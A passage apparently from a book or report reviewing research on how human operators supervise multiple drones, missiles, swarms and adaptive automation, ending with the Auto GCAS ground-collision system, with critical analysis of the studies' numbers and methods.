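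fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1 = 120 / 20 + 1 = 7

This assumes that each vehicle needs help just as the operator finishes with the one before. In *Humans and Autonomy*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017) object that such figures are useful only if operators can schedule their attention, which combat often prevents.

Olsen and Goodrich also warn against treating neglect time as a goal in itself. A designer can lengthen it by slowing the robot down, which achieves nothing if the task is to arrive quickly. An operator who distrusts a robot will shorten neglect time by stepping in sooner. Interaction time varies too, because each extra robot gives the operator more to remember.

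A long neglect time doesn't mean that an armed drone can safely be left alone. Neglect time depends on how well a vehicle is performing its task, and a drone flying efficiently towards the wrong target may seem to be performing well.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, extended the formula to include the time a vehicle spends waiting for attention. If each vehicle in the example waits 20 seconds before the operator turns to it, the fan-out falls from seven to four:

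fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1 = 120 / (20 + 20) + 1 = 4

A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. To measure both, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them officers or officer cadets, each supervise four simulated drones attacking enemy air defences. Three people used each of four displays:

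- a table of times and targets
- the same information as a graphical timeline
- the timeline with warnings of busy periods and suggestions for rescheduling
- the timeline with management by exception, in which the software armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds

Problems that operators failed to notice caused 63 percent of all waiting in the easier sessions and 72 percent in the harder ones, far more than queues did. Some participants forgot to fire and left a drone circling, while others let one fly into a threat area. Including waiting time cut the estimated fan-out by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the display.

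Management by exception reduced operators' capacity the least, by 36 percent, and they lost that capacity because they missed things. The group that received rescheduling suggestions struggled most. The designers had meant the suggestions to reduce workload, but these operators became absorbed in perfecting the timetable and lost track of the drones.

With only three people per display, the exact percentages mean little. The researchers also inferred that an operator was unaware of a problem if a drone needed help and the operator was doing nothing, so they could have miscounted someone who was thinking silently about it. But the waits were long enough to show that leaving them out of the calculation overestimates fan-out.

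### Redirecting Tomahawks in flight

The Tomahawk is an American cruise missile with a range of about 1,000 miles. Crews could not change the course of earlier versions after launch. The Tactical Tomahawk can take a new target in flight, so the Navy needed someone to decide which missile to divert. The Navy expected to launch up to 128 missiles in a single strike. Shephard's *Raytheon demonstrates Tomahawk re-targeting* (2015) reports a test in which a missile launched from the destroyer USS Gridley took a reconnaissance photograph and then flew to a new target on command.

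Before the missile entered service, Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain built a simulation of the job and tested 42 US Navy personnel on it. Each participant supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles, redirected some of them to urgent targets and answered questions from a simulated superior. With 16 missiles, participants performed significantly worse on three measures. Air traffic controllers show a similar decline when they handle 17 aircraft instead of 10 or 11.

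The experiment also supported a rule of thumb that performance drops markedly when an operator's busy time, the share of time spent actively working on a task, exceeds about 70 percent. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies with the same result. Operators need some of the remaining time to look around and notice what has changed.

The superior's questions arrived in a chat window and had an effect the researchers had not planned to study. Cummings's *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* describes participants who kept answering messages while a missile urgently needed a new target, even though their instructors had repeatedly told them that chat was the least important task. Those who kept answering for more than ten seconds after a retargeting alert had lower overall scores. The correlation was moderate, and Cummings calls the analysis exploratory, but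 it shows that an operator can be busy with the wrong task. Measuring only how long the operator is busy would not reveal this.

The evidence about situation awareness is less clear. The published study found that it fell significantly with 16 missiles, but Cummings's paper on the chat window reports no significant difference between workload levels. She suggests that the questions used to measure awareness may not have been sensitive enough, or that the chat window distracted people.

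Twelve missiles is high compared with other studies. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues attribute the differences to the operator's task. Keeping an aircraft stable takes constant attention, choosing its route takes less, and setting its mission goals takes attention only occasionally. The table lists results from their review.

| Vehicles | What the operator did | Number per operator |
|---|---|---|
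| Small reconnaissance drones | Navigated and searched, with reliable automated help | 2 |
| Combat drones | Accepted, rejected or replaced proposed plans | 4 in the final design, after tests with up to 8 |
| Combat drones | Managed attacks on air defences under a heavy workload | About 5 |
| Loitering search munitions | Set only high-level goals | 8, assuming automation that did not yet exist |
| Tactical Tomahawk missiles | Chose new targets | 12 |

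These studies used different tasks and standards of success, so the table does not establish a staffing limit for a new system. It does show that the number of vehicles one operator can handle depends heavily on how much of the flying and navigating the machine can do reliably.

### Help that makes errors more likely

Software could help the Tomahawk operator by recommending which missile to divert. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested this on 64 engineering students with a paper version of the display. The display listed the missiles that could reach an urgent target and the time left to redirect each. In one of the two trials, it also ranked three candidates with shaded circles, using black for the best.

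The ranking was wrong for half the students, because they had received intelligence that made a different missile the right choice and that the algorithm could not take into account. Students decided significantly faster with the ranking, whether it was right or wrong, but they gave significantly more wrong answers when it was wrong. This is automation bias, as in the battlefield experiment by Rovira and colleagues.

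Because of this result, the software in the next prototype found every missile that could reach the target and displayed them all without a ranking. A computer is well suited to checking fuel and warheads across 128 missiles, which is tedious and follows fixed rules, but choosing among the candidates may depend on something only the operator knows. The students were not missile controllers and the test was on paper, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a ship. Still, a ranking that saves time can hide the cases in which the operator's knowledge matters.

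### Consent or exception for several drones

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared three ways of supervising simulated drones: manual control, management by consent and management by exception. They varied the automation's reliability and the number of drones, up to four. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues report that, in this study and a later one by the same group, management by consent gave the best performance and situation awareness and the most trust. When the automation was less reliable, operators trusted it less as the number of drones grew, but trusted it more if they took an active part in planning and carrying out decisions.

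Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, which also used four drones, seems to contradict this, since management by exception reduced capacity the least. But the two experiments tested different things. None of Cummings and Mitchell's displays offered plain management by consent. Their software also fired only when a drone was over its assigned target at the scheduled time, so operators had less need to catch its mistakes than they would with an unreliable aid.

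Management by consent can also fail when there are more drones. In the tests with up to eight combat drones listed in the table, operators got used to accepting proposals that were usually right and largely stopped refusing them, though they still could. They attacked more things that were not targets when the automation did more. Consent therefore protects against errors only if the operator has time to consider each request, which depends on how many requests arrive.

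### How busy is the operator?

If 12 vehicles each need a 15-second decision every 4 minutes, the operator is busy for 180 of every 240 seconds, or 75 percent of the time. That is above the 70 percent threshold. The fan-out formula gives a capacity of 16 vehicles, because the operator can leave each one alone for 225 seconds and 225 / 15 + 1 = 16. But an operator with 16 vehicles would be busy every second. Staying below 70 percent would limit the operator to 11 vehicles.

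Queues explain part of the problem. If requests arrive at random and each takes the same time to answer, a standard formula gives a rough average for how long one waits before the operator starts on it:

average wait = busy share × decision time / (2 × (1 − busy share))

When requests take up 75 percent of the operator's time, the average wait is 22.5 seconds. At 90 percent, it is 67.5 seconds. The formula somewhat overstates the wait for a group of only 12 vehicles, but it shows why a small increase in work can cause a long delay when the operator is already busy. If a vehicle needs its answer within 20 seconds, even a fast and careful operator will answer many requests too late at 75 percent.

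If the system instead requires the operator's consent for only a quarter of decisions and makes the rest itself, the operator spends 45 of every 240 seconds on those requests, or about 19 percent of the time, and the average wait drops below 2 seconds.

The operator no longer sees the other three-quarters of the decisions, or 135 of the 180 that the 12 vehicles make each hour. If 2 percent of those 135 are wrong, two or three errors an hour go unseen. Which errors these are depends on how the software picks the decisions it refers to the operator. If it refers the ones rated with the lowest confidence, the operator won't see errors rated with high confidence. The Patriot software's classification of the Tornado as a missile could have been such an error, because the aircraft's flight path fully matched the software's criteria for one.

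The operator also loses the routine cases that show what normal behaviour looks like, so each request may take longer to understand. Cummings and Mitchell describe the extra time needed to turn to a new problem but could not separate it from the rest of the interaction time. If it lengthened each decision from 15 to 25 seconds, the operator would still be busy only 31 percent of the time, so the workload figures look good even when the operator understands less.

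The operator could spend some of the saved time on spot checks. Reviewing a random fifth of the unseen decisions would take another 11 percent of the operator's time and bring the total to about 30 percent. Checks done afterwards could reveal that the software was making a certain kind of mistake, but they could not undo a strike.

Switching the remaining decisions to management by exception would keep the time saving only if the operator left some actions unexamined. Properly examining every action before its veto expired would still take 15 seconds each, which would put the operator back at 75 percent.

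Barnes and colleagues describe another approach, in which a software agent supervises the vehicles and the operator supervises the agent. In the laboratory's convoy simulations, the agent, called RoboLeader, suggested new routes when something unexpected happened. Short explanations of its reasons made operators less likely to misuse the automation, but superfluous information hurt their performance. Such an agent leaves the operator fewer things to handle directly, and it also adds a layer of software between the operator and each vehicle.

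### DARPA's swarm of 100 vehicles

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried commanding a much larger group through software in its OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics programme, or OFFSET. The programme's goal was to launch 250 air and ground vehicles from a small area, according to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown, 2023). It held six field exercises in mock towns the US Army uses for training. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) covers one of the two main teams at the last exercise, held at Fort Campbell in November 2021.

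The team's swarms included up to 139 drones, 44 ground robots and 100 simulated vehicles, though not all at once. The physical vehicles were small commercial models that cost about $750 to $3,900 each. They searched the town for printed tags that stood for enemies, explosives, civilians and intelligence. Some tags could "neutralise" a vehicle by radio, and the vehicle then had to stop its task until a simulated medic revived it.

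One swarm commander, in a room with no view of the vehicles, directed all of this through a virtual reality headset. The headset showed a three-dimensional model of the town that the commander could turn, enlarge and move through. Before the mission, the team wrote a plan in phases, and the commander started each phase when conditions seemed right. The commander could also order a "tactic", such as surveying a building. A program called the dispatcher then chose nearby vehicles with the right equipment, and the vehicles planned their own routes.

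To measure the commanders' workload, the researchers fitted them with chest straps that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and microphones that recorded speech. Every five seconds, an algorithm used these signals and the noise in the room to estimate workload on a scale where 60 or more counted as overload. An earlier laboratory system had used the same method to change its own level of automation.

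Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (about 3 percent) showed overload, roughly half an hour in all. The worst shift was on 16 November, when the team launched as many vehicles as possible in front of visitors. Overload showed in 16 percent of the estimates during the 35 minutes the visitors watched, and in just under 5 percent afterwards.

The commander's activity during these peaks matters more than the average. The highest estimate came while the commander was trying to find out which vehicles were still blocked, and whether those coming back had finished their tasks or been neutralised. The longest overload lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds, while the commander was trying to count the vehicles that were still active and those that needed new batteries. The commander could start a plan for dozens of vehicles within seconds, but had to work hard to find out what had happened to them.

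Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with an emphatic yes, because the commanders completed their missions. Adams said in an Oregon State University release that overload was frequent but lasted only a few minutes at a time. That is tolerable in a search mission, but it is a long time for someone who has to stop an attack, given that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute.

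The 3 percent figure is also uncertain because the workload estimates contain errors in both directions. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers used a constant average from a model for visual workload, although one commander considered vision the largest part of the job. That constant could not show when there was too much to look at. The noise meter failed during every shift, and speech data were missing from several. Stress seems to have pushed some estimates too high, and the commanders rated their own workload well below what the algorithm calculated.

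Both commanders had helped develop the system and used it for several hours a week, and all three authors worked for organisations on the team that built it. A newly trained soldier might find the job much harder. The commander also had help from people who watched for safety, changed batteries and walked among the landed drones to revive them, and from the experimenter, who relayed radio messages. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), another account of work in OFFSET, divides the human team into five roles. Its swarm commander plans the mission but does not directly command the swarm, which has a separate operator and a "swarm health engineer". "One person, 100 robots" describes who gave the orders in the trial that Adams and colleagues studied, but omits the people who kept the robots going.

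The number of working vehicles also rose and fell throughout a shift, as the commander launched new groups and the mock enemy neutralised others. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) examines how such changes affect an operator. It draws on earlier research into workload history, that is, whether a busy or quiet spell affects people's later performance. If it does, a test with a constant number of vehicles may give a misleading estimate of how many an operator can handle in combat.

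### Commanding a swarm and stopping one vehicle

The OFFSET commander could intervene by clicking on a vehicle and using a menu to order it to stop or return to the launch area, or by ending a tactic from a side panel that listed all the active ones. But the first method required the commander to find the right vehicle. The dispatcher had usually chosen the vehicles, and a drone with a low battery could hand its task to another, so the commander might know that a building was under surveillance without knowing which drones were watching it.

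Suppose 20 drones in a swarm of 100 begin heading for the wrong place, and the commander needs 6 seconds to find, check and stop each one. The last drone stops after two minutes, having flown 1.2 km at 10 metres per second. A single command to the whole swarm would be much faster, but it would also halt the 80 drones that were working properly. Ending one tactic is a good compromise if it involves exactly those 20 drones, so how the software groups vehicles affects how precisely a person can intervene.

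Stopping a drone may also create a new problem. Drones at Fort Campbell could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes on a battery, and vehicles often blocked each other's paths, especially after a mass launch. Brown attributes this partly to satellite positioning errors, which meant the vehicles needed more space between them. A blocked vehicle first tried to free itself. If that failed, the commander could "nudge" it, which made a drone climb before it looked for a new route. On the visitors' day, the commander stepped in earlier than usual to clear blockages, which caused some of the first overloads.

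Commands cannot reach a vehicle that has lost its network link. The vehicles communicated over a mobile phone network that needed a clear line of sight to its base station, so they regularly lost contact. On 17 November, in the strongest wind gusts the team had flown in, the network kept failing for the first hour and a half. Each time the team restarted it, they also had to restart the dispatcher and every vehicle. The commander's own software crashed as well, and after the restart it did not show the tactic the commander had just ordered. The failures mostly kept the drones on the ground. If the network had failed while the swarm was in the air, the commander could not have sent a stop command.

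In some swarms, the operator gives no orders to individual vehicles and so has none to cancel. *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) describes a method tried at an earlier OFFSET exercise, in which the operator marks areas of interest on a tablet and the vehicles coordinate to cover them. Each vehicle continually adjusts its path so that the swarm spends the right share of its time in each area. The operator doesn't need to manage any single vehicle, so the method could reduce workload, although the authors had not yet tested that. But if the operator removed one vehicle from a marked area, the others would probably move to fill the gap. To keep the swarm away from a place, the operator would have to change the instructions for all the vehicles, and the change would have to reach every one.

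## Experiments with automation that changes its own level

At Fort Campbell, the swarm's software did not act on the estimates of its commander's workload. Adaptive automation would use such estimates to take over some of the work. This is attractive because a fixed level of automation has to suit both quiet periods and the most demanding ones. Adaptable automation lets the operator change the level instead. *What to Automate* (2013) gives the example of an aircraft autopilot.

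### The control loop

An adaptive system repeatedly measures the operator or the situation, compares the result with a threshold, changes the level of automation if necessary, and notifies the operator.

A quick measurement of an operator's performance is less accurate because it relies on few observations. Suppose a system judges operators by the last four changes on a map and helps anyone who notices fewer than two. An operator who notices only 30 percent of changes will still catch two or more of the four about 35 percent of the time, and will then get no help. A larger sample would be more accurate, but the result might arrive after the busy period had ended.

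A single threshold can also make the system switch back and forth. Suppose an aid comes on when workload exceeds 60 on a 100-point scale, and lowers it by 20 points. An operator at 65 receives the aid and drops to 45. The system then withdraws the aid because 45 is below 60, the workload returns to 65, and the cycle starts again. Designers can prevent this with two thresholds that are at least as far apart as the aid's effect:

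switch-on threshold − switch-off threshold ≥ reduction in workload from the aid

In this example, the aid should stay on until the measured workload falls below 40. A minimum time between changes would stop noisy readings from causing further switches, but it would also delay some changes the operator needs.

Telling the operator about a change in automation level matters because someone who doesn't know the current level can misjudge an ordinary command, as the tactical director did before the Patriot launch that killed Lieutenant White. But the notice can also distract the operator. In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009) found that people noticed 35 percent of an icon's moves on a map while busy with another task, but only 13 percent when a status bar elsewhere on the screen flashed at the same moment. A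 flashing message about a new level of automation could make the operator miss a change they need to see.

The greatest danger is when the system responds to operator overload by switching from management by consent, where it acts only with the operator's approval, to management by exception, where it acts unless the operator objects. The system can then act without a reply when the operator is least likely to give one.

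### What should trigger a change?

Parasuraman and colleagues list four kinds of trigger for changing the level of automation, and designers can combine them. The table below gives a weakness of each. Parasuraman and colleagues point out the weaknesses of critical events and models, while the other two follow from how the measurements work.

| Trigger | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Critical event | An attack begins and the aircraft activates all its defences | Designers have to foresee the event, and the trigger ignores how well the operator is coping |
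| Performance | The operator misses too many changes on a map | Help arrives only after the errors |
| Physiological signals | Heart rate or pupil size suggests a high workload | Stress, movement or lighting can change the same signals |
| Model of the operator | The system helps in a phase when operators usually struggle | It treats all operators alike |

Most designs try to detect high workload. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* acknowledges that researchers still find the concept hard to make concrete. At Fort Campbell, stress seems to have inflated the estimates that an adaptive system would have acted on.

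Requiring two triggers to agree would reduce false alarms but miss more real overloads. If each trigger detects 80 percent of overloads and their errors are independent, only 64 percent of overloads will set off both.

The same signals can also show whether an aid has helped. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive ground control system of muliple-UAV operators in a simulated environment*, found that operators' pupil size and gaze changed in ways consistent with lower workload when they used the study's adaptive station. Lower workload is encouraging, but it may also mean that operators are checking less.

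### Letting the pilot set limits beforehand

British defence researchers tried to avoid surprises in the Cognitive Cockpit, a project of the late 1990s and early 2000s for single-seat fast jets. One part of the system monitored the pilot's physiology and behaviour, another assessed the tactical situation and suggested actions, and a third used their output to decide which tasks to automate.

Before a mission, the pilot agreed how much authority the computer would have over each task. The researchers called the scheme Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks (PACT) and gave it six levels.

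| PACT level | What the computer may do | What the pilot does |
|---|---|---|
| Commanded | Nothing | Performs the task |
| At call | Advise when the pilot asks | Asks, decides and acts |
| Advisory | Offer advice | Decides and acts |
| In support | Advise, and act with authorisation | Authorises the action |
| Direct support | Act unless the pilot revokes the action | Can veto |
| Automatic | Carry out the task | Can interrupt |

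"In support" is management by consent, and "direct support" is management by exception. A pilot might let the computer release decoy flares automatically but keep weapon release at "in support". The computer could then take on more work in a crisis but would still need the pilot's consent to release weapons.

The agreement makes changes easier to predict, but the pilot has to agree before knowing what will happen. Aegis captains face the same difficulty when they activate rules for automatic fire. A pilot may also forget which of many tasks the computer is currently allowed to perform, so the display still has to show the current level of automation.

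### Calling a play

Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed a different approach called Playbook, after the book of rehearsed moves that a sports team uses. Each play has a name, a goal and a set of permitted ways to reach it. An operator might only tell a group of drones to search a valley, or might also specify which drones to send, which route to take and what to avoid. The software fills in whatever the operator leaves open, so the operator sets the level of automation by giving more or less detail. The OFFSET commander's tactics worked in a similar way.

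Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues tested a simple version in *A Flexible Delegation Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Robots* (2005). People commanded up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag. They performed best when they could use both plays and manual waypoints, though their workload rose slightly. In another experiment, flexible interfaces beat restricted ones when people supervised four robots, but not eight. An operator near the limit of their fan-out may have no time to choose how to delegate.

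### The 2009 experiment

In their main experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues tested whether a system could make that choice for the operator. Sixteen adults aged 18 to 28 each completed 12 reconnaissance missions of five minutes, supervising one simulated drone and one ground robot. They had six seconds to identify each of 20 targets from the drone, and had to restart or reroute the robot at seven stops. They also answered radio calls and pressed a key whenever they saw an icon move on the map.

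The experiment had three conditions. In the manual condition, participants did everything themselves. In the static condition, software took over target identification halfway through every mission. In the adaptive condition, the software took over at the same point, but only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the first four icon moves. The first two rows of the table cover the second half of the missions.

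| | Manual | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon moves noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Awareness questions answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating, out of 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Both forms of automation beat manual control on all three measures. Adaptive automation also beat static automation on icon moves and workload, but it did not significantly improve answers to the awareness questions. Each half-mission had only two of these questions. The rise from 42.9 to 57.8 percent is an improvement of about 35 percent, although the paper also gives it as 54 percent.

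The researchers credit the extra benefit to giving help only when someone needed it. Their results make this hard to accept, because the software stayed off in only four of the 64 adaptive missions. In the other 60, participants received the same help at the same moment as in the static condition, yet they did better. Leaving out the participants who had received no help did not change the result.

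Better timing cannot explain that difference, which may be due to chance or to something else that varied between the conditions. The experiment is good evidence that handing over one of four tasks frees attention for the others, but weak evidence that the system should decide when to hand it over. A stronger test would compare help at moments of overload with the same amount of help at random moments.

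The software also changed level no more than once per mission, so the experiment could not reveal problems with rapid switching. The experiment also did not include deliberate target misidentifications to test whether participants would notice them. The results therefore describe workload and awareness when the aid works, but provide little evidence about an operator's ability to correct it.

### Should the operator or the system decide?

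Two experiments that compared adaptive and adaptable control reached different conclusions. In one, reported in *Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System for Invoking Automation* (Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, 2006), people performed several flight-related tasks. For one group, brain signals determined when a tracking task became automatic, while another group switched it themselves. Those who switched it themselves reported a higher workload, were less aware of their instruments, and performed worse on a resource-management task.

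Kidwell, Calhoun and colleagues (2012) compared the two methods for supervising simulated drones in *Adaptable and Adaptive Automation for Supervisory Control of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*. Choosing the level again added to the workload, but this time the people who chose it noticed more changes and felt more confident about their decisions.

In both experiments, choosing the level took effort, but the results conflicted on whether it improved awareness, perhaps because the tasks and triggers differed. For weapons, adaptable control has the further advantage that an operator who has just set the level is more likely to know what it is, though neither experiment measured this. Together, these points favour adaptive control for routine work such as sorting sensor data, and operator control over anything that changes who authorises an attack. Emergencies that leave the person no time to respond,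 such as an aircraft about to hit the ground, need separate treatment.

### More automation and worse recovery

Any system that raises its own level of automation under pressure also makes its operator depend on it more. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments to study the effects of increasing the "degree of automation". The degree increases when the machine does more within a stage or takes over later stages, such as choosing an action.

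The analysis used rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A positive value means the outcome tended to rise with more automation, and a negative value means it tended to fall.

| Outcome | Average correlation | Number of experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Performance when the automation worked | +0.51 | 16 |
| Performance after it broke down | −0.34 | 9 |
| Workload that operators reported | −0.24 | 12 |
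| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 11 |

People performed better with more automation while it worked, but worse when it failed and they had to do the task themselves. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The evidence that more automation reduced workload was weaker. The average reduction narrowly missed statistical significance, and workload rose in two experiments.

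The trade-off was sharpest where the machine went from analysing information to choosing actions. In six experiments that spanned this change, the rank correlation between level of automation and performance was +0.68 in normal operation and −0.90 after a breakdown. Only two of the six experiments seem to have measured recovery from a breakdown, so the second figure is not conclusive. Rank correlations also show how consistently performance fell, not how far. An experiment with just two levels of automation can produce only −1, 0 or 1, however small the difference in performance.

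Other results, including those of Rovira's battlefield experiment, suggest the same conclusion. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports an experiment in which a computer found and identified targets for pilots. Pilots responded faster to a separate monitoring task when they kept control of weapon release than when the system was fully automatic. Having a decision to make may have kept them more alert.

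### Do trained crews behave differently?

Most of the 18 experiments used students and fairly simple tasks. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the lumberjack effect among licensed nuclear power crews, who carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale control room simulator with different amounts of automated help. The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, and the researchers did not find the expected effects on workload or on performance after a failure.

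Wickens and colleagues replied with five objections:

- The failure was a valve that did not close. The automation itself kept working, so the crews never had to recover from its loss.
- The test of awareness asked which readings were important, and a crew can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.
- The operators' own ratings suggested that they felt more out of the loop with more automation.
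- With eight crews, the study may have been too small to detect a difference.
- The study did not measure performance when everything was working, so it could not compare the two situations.

In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each point and kept their conclusion. Their doubts predate this experiment. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they list simulator studies from 1997 onwards and argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so designers should draw their principles from studies of complex work rather than use laboratory results to predict how such work will go.

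The objection about sample size is hard to dismiss, since eight crews are too few to show that an effect is absent. The objection about the valve matters less for military purposes, because the software that classified the Tornado as a missile did not break down either. It applied its criteria as written. Crews need to cope with failed equipment, wrong advice and the complete loss of an aid, and an experiment on one of these may reveal little about the others.

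No study on either side tested weapons crews. The nuclear study is a good reason not to assume that trained people lose awareness whenever automation increases, but the Patriot and Gettysburg shootdowns show that training and realistic work do not remove the danger. An armed force would have to test its own crews on its own system with several kinds of unexpected failure.

### STAR-SKY: a pilot accepts or refuses the AI's help

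*Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) describes STAR-SKY, one of the newest military test systems. Researchers from the French company Thales, the French air force academy and the US Air Force Research Laboratory use this flight simulator to study how pilots and AI share control. Participants flew a simulated Rafale fighter, struck ground targets, refuelled in the air, and avoided missiles and forbidden airspace.

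The pilots flew under three conditions. In the reference condition, they had no help. In the "manual" condition, they could switch on a simple autopilot that controlled altitude and heading. In the "dynamic" condition, an AI system recommended that it take over those controls and fly to the next goal, and the pilot accepted or refused.

| Average result | No help | Autopilot | AI recommendations |
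|---|---|---|---|
| Mission performance | 64.4% | 81.3% | 88.8% |
| Missed strikes | 33.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Workload, out of 20 | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.6 |
| Alertness, out of 5 | 2.75 | 3.0 | 4.4 |

Most of the improvement in performance came from the ordinary autopilot. The AI's clearest additional effect was on alertness, which the participants rated themselves.

Paul and colleagues do not report how many people took part or test whether the differences were statistically significant. The averages would fit eight flights per condition with three targets each, for example if four people flew each condition twice. In that case, participants would have missed 8, 3 and 2 of the 24 strikes in each condition, only one fewer with the AI than with the autopilot.

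Practice may also have improved results in the AI condition. The paper lists the sessions as no help, autopilot and AI, followed by the same three again, on almost the same mission. If participants flew them in that order, they had more practice before each AI session than before the two sessions preceding it.

Because the pilot can refuse, this is management by consent applied to the transfer of control. The published results do not include how often pilots refused or whether they refused bad recommendations, so they do not show how well that safeguard works. The researchers suggest measuring takeovers and adding warnings before control is transferred. Unlike the experiment, their planned wider STAR system would allow AI to bypass the human's choice and take direct control when time is very short.

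### A model of "dynamic autonomy calibration"

Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, use the term "dynamic autonomy calibration" for a mathematical model that they ran without human participants. It tracks six quantities, including the human's trust and workload and the AI's authority. With the values in their example, authority changes at this rate:

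rate of change = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

The example is an invented cyberattack that would shut down a coastal city's air defences for an hour but could also cut hospital data links. A human planner and an AI system assess whether the expected civilian harm is proportionate to the military gain. In the simulation, the AI's authority rose for about 30 minutes, then collapsed along with trust. The attack's proportionality score was positive for only 44 percent of the planning time, which the researchers treat as a reason to delay, abandon or redesign the attack.

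Maathuis and Cools consider the model effective partly because it reduces the AI's authority under uncertainty, as one would expect from military doctrine. But they wrote that behaviour into the equations, so seeing it in the output is not independent evidence that the model is effective.

The equation does not guarantee that authority falls whenever uncertainty spikes, which is the researchers' stated policy. In the example, trust starts at 0.40, awareness at 0.25 and uncertainty at 0.35, so authority rises at a rate of 0.18. If uncertainty jumped to 1, authority would still rise slightly, because the two positive terms add up to 0.2675 and uncertainty subtracts only 0.25. The workload equation, as printed, also makes workload fall fastest when the human does all the work by hand.

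The model is still useful for considering what to do when someone is overloaded. Most adaptive systems give the machine more to do. Maathuis and Cools would instead reduce the AI's authority and slow the flow of tasks, since an overloaded person cannot supervise the AI properly. A staff planning an attack can often accept that delay. An air defence crew cannot slow down incoming missiles, so the same rule would give them more work and no extra time to do it.

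## Auto GCAS: a system that takes the controls from the pilot

In the systems described so far, people are supposed to catch a machine's mistakes. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which many American fighters carry, reverses those roles. When an aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system takes the controls from the pilot, flies the aircraft clear and then returns control. The pilot can stop it, which makes it a form of management by exception, but it exists for pilots who are unconscious or unaware of the danger.

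In a controlled flight into terrain, a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. DVIDS's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. Some of the pilots have lost their sense of which way is up, and others have passed out because a hard turn drained the blood from their brains. These blackouts last 12 seconds on average, followed by another 15 seconds of recovery, according to The Aviationist's *Automatic Terrain Awareness and Warning System Certified on USMC F/A-18s* (2025). Earlier systems mostly gave warnings, which an unconscious pilot cannot respond to.

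*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a student F-16 pilot passed out over Arizona in May 2016 while turning at nearly 9 g, or nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted "recover" over the radio. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third call and levelled the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Thuloweit reports in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that the student woke to his instructor's voice and began to pull up, but the system had already started the recovery.

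### How the recovery works

The F-16 version repeats the same steps throughout a flight:

1. The computer predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now.
2. It compares that path with a profile of the ground ahead, taken from a stored terrain map, plus a safety buffer.
3. If the path clears the buffer, it does nothing.
4. If the path touches the buffer, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g.
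5. Once the aircraft is sure to clear the terrain, the pilot gets the controls back.

Because the computer tests the recovery path, a pilot can dive steeply at the ground without triggering anything, as long as there is still room to pull out. A simplified formula gives the height an aircraft needs for that:

height lost ≈ speed² × (1 − cos(dive angle)) / net upward acceleration

An aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second, with its wings already level, loses about 140 metres of height as it levels out with a 5 g pull. After gravity, that pull leaves about 4 g, or 39 metres per second squared. The aircraft must therefore start pulling up at least about 140 metres above the ground, and higher if it has to roll upright first or keep a safety buffer.

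### What pilots count as too early

A system that pulled up well before the last moment would be safer in each dive but would disrupt attack runs and low flying. To find out how long the system had to wait, testers in 1995 had pilots fly at the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and start an aggressive recovery when they reached their limit of comfort. After each run, the pilots rated their timing and anxiety, which helped show whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended.

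The designers measured results in seconds before the last possible moment to pull up, whereas earlier efforts had used height above the ground. They settled on 1.5 seconds. A recovery that starts with less than that to spare doesn't count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) call this margin the "nuisance budget" in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*.

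The aircraft in the example descends 100 metres every second, so it loses 150 metres in 1.5 seconds, and the system should not act above about 290 metres. If the system had to request consent and wait 5 seconds for an answer, it would have to make the request at 640 metres, long before most pilots would want it, and an unconscious pilot would not answer.

### Avoiding collisions comes last

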